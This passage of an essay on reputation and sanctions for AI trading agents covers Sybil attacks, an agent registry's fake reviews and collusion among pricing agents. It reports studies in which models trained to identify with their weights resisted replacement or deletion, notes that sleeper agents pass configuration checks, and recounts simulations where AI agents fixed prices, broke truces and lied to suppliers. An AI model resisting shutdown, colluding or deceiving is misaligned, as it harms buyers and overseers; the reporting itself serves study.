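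The experiments on reputation address only part of this argument. Hu and colleagues point out that RepuNet succeeded in a setting with persistent identities and stable configurations, and the same is true of CoopEval and ALIGN. No agent in these experiments could abandon an identity with a bad reputation, and no operator replaced a model halfway through, so the results can't show that reputation would survive in an open market.

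The agents in these experiments had no bodies, their models didn't learn during play, and their only memory was text. Two models in ALIGN nevertheless helped strangers when a good reputation was valuable and refused when it wasn't. This is good evidence against the claim that such agents can't respond to sanctions. Testing the claim about identity would require letting agents buy new names at different prices and letting operators swap models during the game.

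### What an agent treats as itself

Even if an agent responds to threats, it may not respond to one against its name. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which Douglas and colleagues (2026) changed what a model identified as itself: a single running instance, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its persona, or the whole system of model, memory and tools. This altered the model's behaviour as much as changing its goals did. Models also described themselves differently depending on what an interviewer seemed to expect.

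Hao and Ho (2026) studied a closely related question in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers to what "I" refers to: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues stated what would count as the same self and what would end it, but contained no wishes, plans or value judgements.

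The trained models then made choices in imagined situations. Those trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete those weights, and those trained to identify with the running instance became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. But the models became more willing to accept changes to most of the attributes they hadn't learned to identify with.

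Training also changed how the models treated copies. Models that identified with their weights accepted an identical deployment as themselves in 70% of responses, compared with fewer than 1% for untrained models and none for models that identified with the instance. When a maintainer proposed shutting down the current deployment, the models that identified with their weights approved in 74% of responses if an identical copy would take over, but in 18% if an unrelated system would.

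An agent that identifies with its weights might therefore care little about a boycott of one name if its copies can trade under others, like the twins who are content as long as either succeeds. An agent that identifies with one running instance might see no reputation to protect once its task ends, like a donor who knows the round is the last. Both points are conjectures about trade, because Hao and Ho's models chose between described options and had no reputations to lose.

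Douglas and colleagues recommend helping AI systems develop coherent and cooperative models of themselves. Hu and colleagues object that a coherent persona is not a self. For a buyer, it would be enough if the agent reliably acted to protect its trading name, whether or not its persona is a self. Reliability is hard to judge from what an agent writes about itself. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, propose measures based on traces of how the agent runs, to distinguish agents that only talk like a stable self from those organised like one.

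### Records for operators and for configurations

If the operator bears the loss from a bad reputation, attaching the record to the operator makes sense. Switching models, wiping memory or making another copy then doesn't erase the record, and if one agent steals, all of that operator's agents share the consequences. This works only if the operator can't easily return under a new identity.

Friedman and Resnick propose a way to prevent that without making people reveal who they are. An intermediary gives each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" name for a particular market. They explain the cryptography with an analogy to an envelope. The applicant puts a letter containing the new name inside with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper transfers the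 intermediary's signature to the letter. The applicant can then prove that the name is genuine, but even the intermediary doesn't know whose it is.

Newcomers limited to one name each wouldn't have to pay dues, since none of them could be a cheat returning under a second name. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue names to human beings or count all of one person's companies as one, because forming another company is easy. People might also lend or sell their names. Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be reluctant, but many might accept a stranger's money for a name they don't otherwise use.

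When an operator runs many different agents, its record is also a crude guide to how any one of them will perform. A firm may have an excellent translation agent and a poor security agent, so buyers need a separate record for each agent.

Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that would link an agent to its deployer, its safety certificates and its history of incidents, much as a tail number identifies an aircraft. These would help a buyer find the operator and give different markets a common name for the same agent. Hu and colleagues object that an operator can change an agent's configuration without leaving any visible trace, whereas modifying an aircraft leaves traces and requires new certification.

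Configuration binding is meant to close this gap by cryptographically tying an agent's name to its configuration, so that buyers can detect a change of model, instructions, tools or memory. Hu and colleagues regard Lin and colleagues' zero-knowledge proofs as the most serious attempt so far. These proofs can confirm that an agent is running its declared configuration without revealing the details. Hu and colleagues propose that any change to the configuration should trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation.

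If correcting one line of the instructions erases all of a seller's ratings, an honest operator may leave a known flaw in place. But a rule that allows small changes would let a dishonest operator make a harmful change small enough to pass. Memory is especially hard to handle because it changes with almost every task. Hu and colleagues call the question of how large a change has to be before it counts "granularity", and acknowledge that it is unsolved.

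Binding also can't reveal how a configuration will behave in a situation nobody has tested. A sleeper agent would pass every check because its configuration never changes. Binding also doesn't stop an operator from registering the same software under a new name, unless the market lets buyers search for earlier names with the same configuration. Even then, a trivial edit might defeat the search.

### Deposits and algorithmic corporations

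A deposit can deter fraud even by a seller with no lasting name, provided that proven fraud makes the seller forfeit more than it gained. An honest newcomer gets a deposit back, unlike an entry price, but this requires someone who can tell honest work from fraud. Friedman and Resnick note that an entry price needs no such authority, which is one reason a market might prefer it.

Deposits become expensive when an agent handles much more money than it earns. An agent that forwards other people's payments for a 1% fee would gain $99 more by stealing $100 than by passing it on. A deposit would have to cover almost the whole amount, unless the agent also feared losing future business. In Gatta and colleagues' model, tying up this money lowers the value of staying in the market and can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its work. They suggest reducing the cost by paying a return on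 the deposit.

Arbel and colleagues want to combine a name, property and a responsible owner in a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) summarizes it as "Owned by humans, run by AIs". An A-corp could own assets, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to be on public record.

The arrangement works through digital keys. A managing agent holds the main key and can issue limited permissions, such as letting one helper read network settings and another spend up to $100. Every legally valid act carries the A-corp's certificate, so a bank or trading partner checks that and doesn't need to know how many agents are involved or whether the same one returns tomorrow. The A-corp can't escape a debt by blaming a helper that exceeded its instructions, since the law recognises no AI party smaller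 than the A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI's acts to a human, from "thick" identity, which belongs to an agent with stable and coherent goals. The public list of owners provides the thin kind. Arbel and colleagues expect the thick kind to emerge because an A-corp's managing agent needs the company's money and computing power to achieve anything, so it has a reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals and to watch the rest. A-corps that choose badly waste their assets and go out of business. If the survivors act as coherent units, the threat of losing assets or reputation should influence them, whether or not any of the software can suffer.

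This prediction assumes that managing agents can recognise which others share their goals, or that competition will remove the failures before they do too much damage. *The Static Agent Assumption* objects that the proposal treats agents as more stable than they are. An A-corp could survive some instability in its parts, as an ordinary company survives staff turnover, but a sudden change in the managing agent would put all the A-corp's assets at risk.

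Whitewashing also remains possible. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose only what they had put into the A-corp and could then start another. Registration costs and capital requirements would make starting again more expensive, courts could pursue owners who left an A-corp with too little money, and buyers could search the register for an owner's earlier failures. All of this depends on an accurate register. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) warned that governments, particularly in the United States, can't determine who controls the companies they charter, and that companies can easily switch to another country's rules. Algorithms could then use a corporate identity to hide that they are algorithms.

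The A-corp would also need a state to create it and courts to hear cases against it. Traders could still apply their own sanctions to A-corps and settle six-cent disputes privately, but the state would provide the names they relied on.

### Agents with nobody behind them

Some agents may have no operator to pursue. Hu and colleagues mention agents started by other agents, agents abandoned by their owners, and agents deployed by online organisations whose members vote through a blockchain. They also describe programs that control their own wallets and pay for their own operation. In their view, there is no one to punish in such cases.

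A boycott can shut down an agent that depends on its earnings. Suppose the agent makes 4 cents on each security check and pays 3 cents a round for its server. It then needs an order in at least three rounds out of four, so even a partial boycott would eventually shut it down. This removes a bad seller even if the agent never understands why it lost orders. If the agent can foresee the shutdown and needs to keep running to achieve its goal, the threat of a boycott may also deter it from cheating.

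An abandoned agent with savings is harder to influence. With $100 in its wallet, it could pay for the same server for more than 3,300 rounds without selling anything. If nobody reads its ratings or updates its configuration, losing customers may have no effect until the money runs out.

An agent that controls its own wallet can also whitewash by itself, by moving its money to a new address, starting a copy there and abandoning the old name. An intermediary that issues one name per person can't prevent this, because there is no person to count, and neither can an A-corp, because it requires a human owner. Buyers could still charge such agents dues or refuse to deal with any name that lacks a known operator. They could also ask for a deposit, which a third party can pay out to a cheated buyer without finding out who, if anyone, controls the wallet.

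## False reputations and how to limit them

Whitewashing gives an operator a clean record, but an operator can also fake a good reputation by opening many wallets and using them to post praise for each other. Computer scientists call these extra names Sybil identities and the trick a Sybil attack, a term from a 2002 paper by John Douceur. A seller of six-cent security checks could open fifty wallets, post fifty glowing reviews and attract buyers before running a single check. The seller could also use the same wallets to post complaints about a rival.

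Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, treat Sybil attacks, whitewashing and dishonest feedback as separate threats. Each agent in the ALIGN gossip experiments had a single identity, so a false accuser could act under only one name, whereas a Sybil attacker can use as many names as it can create.

### Why a copied cluster scores as well as the original

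Suppose buyers B and C have each given seller A a good review. B also sells translations, and C has given it a good review too. A simple count gives A two reviews and B one. A more refined formula gives more weight to reviewers who are well reviewed themselves. For example, each review could count for 1, plus 1 for every review the reviewer has received. B's review of A then counts for 2 and C's for 1, so A scores 3.

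Seller D has no reviews. Its operator opens three more wallets, A′, B′ and C′, and posts the same three reviews among them.

| Agent | Reviewed by | Number of reviews | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 2 | 3 |
| B | C | 1 | 1 |
| C | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A′ | B′ and C′ | 2 | 3 |
| B′ | C′ | 1 | 1 |
| C′ | nobody | 0 | 0 |

D's operator now controls a seller that shares the top score. A different weighting wouldn't help. If every agent in the table swapped names with its copy, the pattern of reviews would be the same, so any formula that uses only this pattern must give A and A′ equal scores. A formula is called symmetric if an agent's score depends only on its place in the pattern.

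*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that the only symmetric formulas that prevent agents from improving their rank with false identities are trivial ones, such as giving everybody the same score. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a stronger version, in which the result holds even if the attacker can add only one identity. PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable.

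The theorem doesn't account for how hard the attack is to carry out. Copying a seller with 1,000 customers takes about 1,000 wallets, which nobody would bother with if each were hard to set up. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman mentions two ways to make this harder: requiring each new user to do some computing or to pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out software. A CAPTCHA would also keep out legitimate customers in a market for AI agents, because they are software.

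The other solution is to give up symmetry. The two clusters look the same only to a buyer that knows nobody in either. A buyer that trusts B from past dealings can follow B's review to A, but no review by anyone it knows leads to A′.

### An open registry of agents

The largest test of reputation without such a starting point is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and anybody can use it. It has three registries:

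- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to an owner, a payment wallet and a file that describes the agent and lists its endpoints, the addresses where other software can reach it. The owner can transfer the entry, so a name with good reviews can change hands.
- The reputation registry stores reviews. A review consists of a number and optional labels for what the number measures. Any address can review any agent, except that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't review it.
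- The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the work and has a deposit at risk.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, published in June 2026, measured the first two registries on three blockchains from their launch to May 13, 2026. The researchers found no validation registry operating on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
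|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews posted by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
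| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 7% of the more than 173,000 registrations had a valid file and a declared endpoint, and declaring an endpoint doesn't prove that anything answers there. More than 49,000 entries used the same template describing a trading agent, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. Some bulk registration is innocent. For example, one account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses.

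The reviews are even less informative. The registry doesn't require a reviewer to have dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of the reviews on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made any stablecoin payment of the kind x402 uses.

The scores also mix different units. Some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100, while some enter yes or no, a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's built-in summary averages whatever numbers it gets, and the permitted range is practically unlimited. To move an average of m over n reviews to a target t, an attacker needs just one more review with the value

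(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. One review of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Limiting reviews to a range of 0 to 100 would block that attack, but not a series of ordinary false reviews. A seller of security checks with ten reviews averaging 80 could raise its average to 90 with ten false scores of 100. Posting them on Base would cost 2.7 cents, less than half the price of one check. Damaging a rival can be even cheaper, since a single zero lowers the average of a seller with ten reviews from 95 to 86. A median resists extreme values better than an average, but an attacker can control it by posting more reviews than the honest customers did. For the agent with 1,552 reviews, that would cost about $4 at Base's prices.

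The standard's specification does warn against averaging everyone's reviews. The summary function takes a list of the reviewers the caller wants to count, and other services are expected to emerge to rate those reviewers. The researchers found that these services did not exist yet. They also didn't establish that false scores had caused anyone to lose money, and little money was at stake. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents in total.

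### Who paid the reviewers' first fee

A new blockchain address can't post a review until somebody sends it currency for the transaction fee. The researchers traced where each reviewer's first currency came from and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, even if they were active on different blockchains.

This method can wrongly flag honest reviewers. If a hundred strangers buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new wallets, the exchange is the first funder of every wallet. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they do not mention excluding exchanges' ordinary wallets. A platform that pays its users' first fees would create the same pattern.

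It can also miss dishonest ones. A careful operator can fund each wallet from a different exchange or use a smart contract. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The researchers found this group only by tracing who had operated the contract.

The reviewers' behaviour is sometimes better evidence than their funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, nearly three-quarters of all the reviews there, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. Unrelated customers of an exchange wouldn't do that, so the finding for BNB Smart Chain is fairly secure, even though the 59% of reviewers flagged there are only 45 wallets. The 90.6% flagged on Base depends more on the funding traces, although the largest groups there also reused the same scores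 and labels.

Coordinated reviews aren't always fraudulent. On Ethereum they look like promotion. Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged reviews raised the score by a median of 11 points, and by almost 16 points if the agent had a valid file and a declared service. But on BNB Smart Chain, flagged reviews lowered scores by a median of 9 points. On Base they hardly changed the median score, and they covered nearly all the rated agents that had no file. It's hard to see who would profit from promoting an empty entry. An automated rating service that scored every agent from several wallets could produce this pattern, and many of the labels on Base concern risk. Buyers would still be wrong to treat such scores as the opinions of independent customers.

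The registries have continued to grow. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026. It still describes ERC-8004 as a proposed standard and cites the May measurements as evidence of its risks. Some projects have added their own protections. One variant of the registry limits review scores to between 0 and 100, and the Helixa service calculates its own score instead of using the built-in average.

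### Making false reviews more expensive

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends changing the standard so that each label has a fixed scale and summaries use a median or discard extreme values. The registry would also limit how much one reviewer can affect a score, which would have helped on Base, where one reviewer posted 1,181 reviews of the same agent. Reviews would need proof of a real transaction, and influencing a score would become more expensive as more money depended on it.

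Proof of payment would exclude reviewers who never bought anything, but an operator can buy from itself. A fake customer pays six cents to the operator's seller, which sends the money back through another wallet for the next fake customer to spend. A thousand "verified" purchases then cost only the transaction fees. Such a scheme is plausible, since Ling and colleagues found that about a fifth of x402 payments went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Giving more weight to customers who spend more has the same weakness, because the same money can circulate many times.

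The researchers also suggest counting all reviewers with a common funder as one. Attackers would respond by funding their reviewers through withdrawals from large exchanges. The registry would then have to either count the attackers' reviewers separately or count thousands of honest exchange customers as a single reviewer.

A deposit that reviewers forfeit for lying would make dishonest reviews costly. But enforcing it would require a judge who can tell whether a six-cent security check was as bad as the review claimed.

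### Trust with a limited capacity

AgentValve, the payment system that Zhang and colleagues propose, starts from particular agents that a buyer trusts. It builds on Bazaar, an earlier design for online marketplaces. Each link between two agents has a capacity, the amount of money that one agent's trust in the other can support. To pay a seller it doesn't know, a buyer needs one or more chains of links to the seller whose combined capacity covers the price.

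In Zhang and colleagues' example, A and C are honest and B is malicious. Two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from the honest agents to B's side of the network. B creates four false identities and gives the links among them capacities as high as 1,000. But any payment from A or C to these identities has to cross one of the two original links, so the honest agents can't have more than 20 at risk at once, however many identities B creates.

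Suppose the capacities are in cents, A and C have one of the two links each, and B's identities all sell fake security checks for six cents:

1. A buys from the first identity, which leaves 4 cents of capacity on A's link.
2. C buys from the second, which leaves 4 cents on C's link.
3. A buys from the third. It sends 4 cents' worth over its own link and 2 cents' worth through C, which it trusts.
4. AgentValve refuses a fourth purchase, because only 2 cents of capacity remain.

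B's identities have taken 18 cents. If the buyers complain, the capacity they used disappears permanently.

Reserving capacity in each step is essential. A buyer could instead score every seller by its maximum flow, the largest amount that could reach the seller through the network. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that under this rule no false identity scores higher than its creator, but the identities can still profit together. In the example, if A trusts C for at least 10, the maximum flow from A to any of B's identities is 20, so 10,000 identities could each have a score of 20. If A treated each score as a separate spending limit, it could lose 200,000. AgentValve prevents this by making all the identities share the same 20.

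Loiseau notes that maximum flow also leaves rankings open to manipulation. Suppose A trusts B for 10 and E for 6, while B trusts E for 8. B's score is 10, and E's is 14 because trust reaches it both directly (6) and through B (8). B can now create a second identity that nobody trusts and move its endorsement of E to that identity. E's score falls to 6, so B ranks first even though its own score is still 10.

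An attacker still needs a link from an honest agent, and usually has to do real work to get one. Seuken and Parkes had argued that any reasonable scoring rule lets an attacker gain unlimited benefits without doing any work, even if each agent calculates scores from its own point of view. Stannat and colleagues reply that the proof leaves out the honest work that first connected the attacker to the network. Once they count that work, the result no longer follows, although they identify other conditions under which the attacker's gains can still grow without limit.

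### Undetected fakes and malicious buyers

AgentValve limits the money at risk at any one moment, not losses over time. The reserved capacity becomes available again if the buyer posts a good review or posts nothing before the deadline. A good review also increases the buyer's direct link to the seller by the price.

A convincing fake can therefore raise the limit. If A is pleased with an empty report of "no flaws found" and praises the seller, A extends another six cents of trust to B's side, and the total rises from 20 to 26. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sellers can cause repeated losses if buyers don't notice bad work in time. This is a serious problem for security checks, because the buyer may not learn about a missed flaw for months. AgentValve limits what an operator gains from extra names, but it doesn't help buyers judge quality.

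Malicious buyers can also attack by filing false complaints, which destroy capacity on every link that carried the payment, including links between honest agents. To get into the network, such a buyer must first pay an honest seller and give it a good review. AgentValve also limits the length of a route. With a limit of six links, each cent an attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most five cents of trust between honest agents. The attacker may recover some of its spending through refunds or by using what it bought, so the damage for each cent it loses could be higher.

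A buyer can also reserve capacity, let the deadline pass without posting a review, and immediately reserve it again. Nobody permanently loses trust as a result, but the repeated reservations block honest buyers who need the same links. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem for later work.

### What AgentValve costs and whom it depends on

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on artificial networks and on one derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, adding up to 10,000 false identities. Under two simpler rules, which counted good reviews or the money spent, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities, while under AgentValve it stayed at the original limit. This result follows from the mathematical proof, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The test doesn't show how real buyers would assign trust, or how easily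 an attacker could win it.

The network derived from Ethereum, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links, was too sparse to be very useful. Even with the most generous settings, AgentValve could route only half of 100 sampled payments. For 44 of the 100, no combination of routes had enough capacity. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, the same settings admitted every payment. The separate star-shaped clusters that Ling and colleagues found in x402 payments look more like the Ethereum network.

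Admitting a payment over a single direct link costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, so the fee alone could be more than three times the price of a security check. Longer routes cost more. Posting a review on Base costs about a twentieth of what it costs on Ethereum. If AgentValve's fees fell by the same proportion, admitting a single-link payment would cost between 0.2 and 1 cent, which might be affordable for a six-cent order.

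Direct links are common because many agents deal with each other repeatedly. In the Ethereum data, 87% of transfers followed an earlier one between the same two parties. AgentValve is cheapest for these repeat buyers, but they need it least because they already have their own experience to go on.

To create the first links, Zhang and colleagues assume a set of honest agents, called TrustRoots, that supply the initial capacity. A new seller can buy capacity from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount. If the fee is six cents, a seller that fakes its first check takes six cents and has no net gain once the buyer complains, while an honest seller earns back its fee with two checks. The fee is an entry price that also buys a limited amount of trust.

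The guarantee fails if a TrustRoot is dishonest, because it can direct buyers' money to its friends. AgentValve doesn't need a company to approve each payment, but somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, and traders have to accept that choice.

### Letting a platform keep the scores

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) argues that existing reputation systems give up one of three properties to achieve the other two: covering many kinds of contribution, working without a trusted authority, and resisting Sybil attacks. ERC-8004 gives up resistance to Sybil attacks. When a marketplace company keeps the scores itself, users have to trust the company as the authority.

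In return, the company can demand a bank account or company registration from each seller, accept reviews only from paying customers, and look for suspicious patterns in data that outsiders never see. Its commission also makes self-dealing more expensive. At 10%, a false purchase of a $200 item costs the operator $20. A false purchase of a six-cent check costs 0.6 cents, so the commission protects small trades much less.

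A company could also pay buyers for honest reviews, even if it doesn't know the quality of what they bought. Loiseau describes a method called peer prediction, which pays a reviewer according to how well the review predicts what another customer of the same seller will say. Suppose half of all sellers are good. Customers of a good seller have a good experience 85% of the time, and customers of a bad one 45%. After one customer has a good experience, the chance that another customer also had one is 71%. After a bad experience, it is 54%. The company uses the review to choose between these two forecasts and pays the reviewer more when the chosen forecast gave a high probability to what the other customer reported. If other customers are honest, a reviewer expects to earn the most by being honest too.

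But reviewers can also agree to always report a good experience, and then each review predicts the next one perfectly. Under the logarithmic payment rule in Loiseau's notes, before the company adds any fixed amount, honest reviewers score −0.63 on average and colluding reviewers score −0.34. Loiseau considers collusion less likely than honesty. That may be true of strangers, who would have to coordinate, but one operator with many accounts can do it alone. So the company must keep out false identities before it can safely pay for reviews.

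In exchange for this protection, traders must trust the company. It might hide complaints about sellers that pay for advertising, or remove a competitor, and outsiders can't recalculate the scores to check. As with the private judge who takes bribes, a large company has more future business to lose if it's caught, but its customers may have nowhere else to go. Strict identity checks would exclude honest agents that have no operator or whose operators want to stay anonymous.

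A seller that leaves a platform usually loses its ratings. An open registry should make reputations portable, but so far ERC-8004 hasn't done so. Among 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on one blockchain had almost no correlation with scores on the other.

Services such as Helixa offer a compromise. The reviews stay public, competing companies calculate scores from them, and a buyer that distrusts one company can switch to another without losing the reviews. This limits what a dishonest company can do, but every company still has to work out which reviews came from real customers.

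## Collusion: when private enforcement serves a cartel

Price-fixing is illegal in the United States and most other large economies, so a member of a cartel (a group of sellers that agree not to compete) can't sue another member for charging too little. A cartel therefore has to rely on private ordering, even where courts may order refunds for cheated buyers. Its members need to find out who has cut prices and then respond by cutting their own or refusing to deal with the offender. Lasting names, public records and fast news help them do this, just as they help honest traders avoid cheats.

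Private enforcement doesn't always help honest trade and price-fixing equally. In CoopEval, enforceable contracts got the models to cooperate in both the trust game and the traveller's dilemma, where cooperating keeps prices up. Records of past play helped only in the trust game. So a reputation system can help honest trade much more than it helps price-fixing, at least among the six models tested.

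### Who bears the cost

Collusion is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* recommends asking who benefits from cooperation between AI agents and who is harmed by it, because more cooperation isn't always safer.

Buyers aren't colluding when they refuse to deal with a seller that faked security checks. The seller could have avoided losing their business by doing the work it was paid for, and the boycott benefits the buyers it would have cheated next.

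Suppose that the established sellers charge nine cents for a check and persuade their software supplier to turn away a newcomer because it charges four. If the newcomer has to close, its customers pay five cents more per check. This is collusion, even if the newcomer had promised the others to charge nine cents, because the customers never agreed to that promise and benefited when the newcomer broke it.

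A Maghribi boycott is harder to classify. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* quotes Greif's account of how the Muslim ruler of Sicily imposed a 10% tariff on the Maghribi traders' imports around 1050, although Islamic law specified 5%. The traders stopped supplying Sicily and sent their goods to Tunisia. After a year, the ruler removed the extra tariff.

The ruler lost revenue that the law didn't allow him to collect. Sicilian customers had done nothing wrong, but for a year they presumably had fewer goods to choose from or paid more for them. After the embargo, they probably gained from the lower tariff, since importers tend to pass part of a tariff on in their prices. The traders asked only for the legal rate. If they had demanded that Sicily shut out their competitors, the same embargo would have served a cartel.

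### How patient price-fixers have to be

Suppose n sellers offer identical security checks that cost two cents each to perform, and agree to charge nine cents each. Buyers place ten orders a round with the cheapest seller, or split them equally if prices are the same. The sellers' total profit, Π, is 70 cents a round, and each earns Π/n.

A seller that charges slightly less gets all ten orders and earns almost the whole 70 cents, but only once. The others then return to competition, which drives the price down to cost and leaves nobody a profit. Keeping to the agreement is worthwhile if

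Π/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With two sellers, each earns 35 cents a round, and δ must be at least 0.5. With five, each earns 14 cents, and δ must be at least 0.8. Π cancels out, so the required δ doesn't depend on the agreed price, and sellers patient enough to hold the price at six cents could also hold it at nine.

This assumes that the others notice a price cut immediately. If a seller gives secret discounts, its rivals lose orders but may not know whether somebody has undercut them or demand has fallen. Let q be the chance in each round that they find out. The discounter earns about Π a round until then, so the condition becomes

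δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + q).

| Chance per round that rivals discover a price cut | Smallest δ, two sellers | Smallest δ, five sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

As in the donation game, a cartel can hold together with less patient members if cheating is more widely visible. Sellers can't easily give secret discounts when customers pay over a public blockchain, because a rival's agent can read the payments as easily as the researchers who counted them.

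Speed has an even larger effect. Suppose δ is 0.5 over a day. If sellers react to one another's prices once a day, an agreement can last between two sellers but not three. If they react every hour, the hourly δ is 0.5^(1/24), or about 0.97, which is enough for 35 sellers. The condition covers only whether an agreement could last, and sellers still have to reach one.

### Agreements between vending machines

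The clearest evidence that AI agents make such agreements comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs. Agents built on different models manage competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each agent tries to make as much money as possible, and the agents can email one another.

A Ukrainian news story by Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how one price agreement failed in a test, published in July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed. All three agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused it of manipulation but didn't report it to the simulated management, reasoning that undercutting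 was competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14, GPT-5.6 Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it.

Management answered every complaint with the same automatic message and never intervened, so the agents had only their own sanctions, which didn't work very well. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had suggested.

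Models differ in how readily they join cartels, even when they come from the same developer. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did.

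In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude. Fable 5 could identify price-fixing as illegal. In one run, it rejected the practice as unethical but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

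In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 suggested or entered a cartel in every one of its six games. Opus 5.5 turned down the idea of colluding on roughly thirty occasions and stayed out of every cartel. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged, so a model that refuses to fix prices isn't necessarily honest in other ways.

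The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* adds a little more evidence. It describes an experiment in which agents played eight-round auctions and could message each other. All the models tested used the messages to agree on and enforce price floors, although no prompt had suggested it.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also keep prices high without communicating. If each has learned that a price cut provokes rivals to cut theirs, none may want to cut first. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is harder to prosecute than a cartel because antitrust law generally requires an agreement.

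Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, recounts a 2020 study that found collusion between simple learning programs. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had the programs, called Q-learners, set prices against each other. Q-learners estimate by trial and error how much each price will earn over time. They settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating, and they learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such programs often need long training and may be easy for competitors to exploit.

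Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high they went. The agents' written plans included avoiding price wars.

Both experiments used copies of one program, so Lee tested mixtures of models, using the cheapest one from each of four developers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash). Lee ran each mixture 20 times. In each run, four sellers set prices at the same time for 200 rounds. The prompt asked for the highest long-run profit but didn't mention coordination, and the agents couldn't communicate. They saw everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds, along with their own sales and profits.

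Each unit cost the sellers 1.00. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. In the table, 0% means the profit under competition and 100% means the profit at 2.05.

| Sellers | Profit, from competition (0%) to monopoly (100%) | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
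| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
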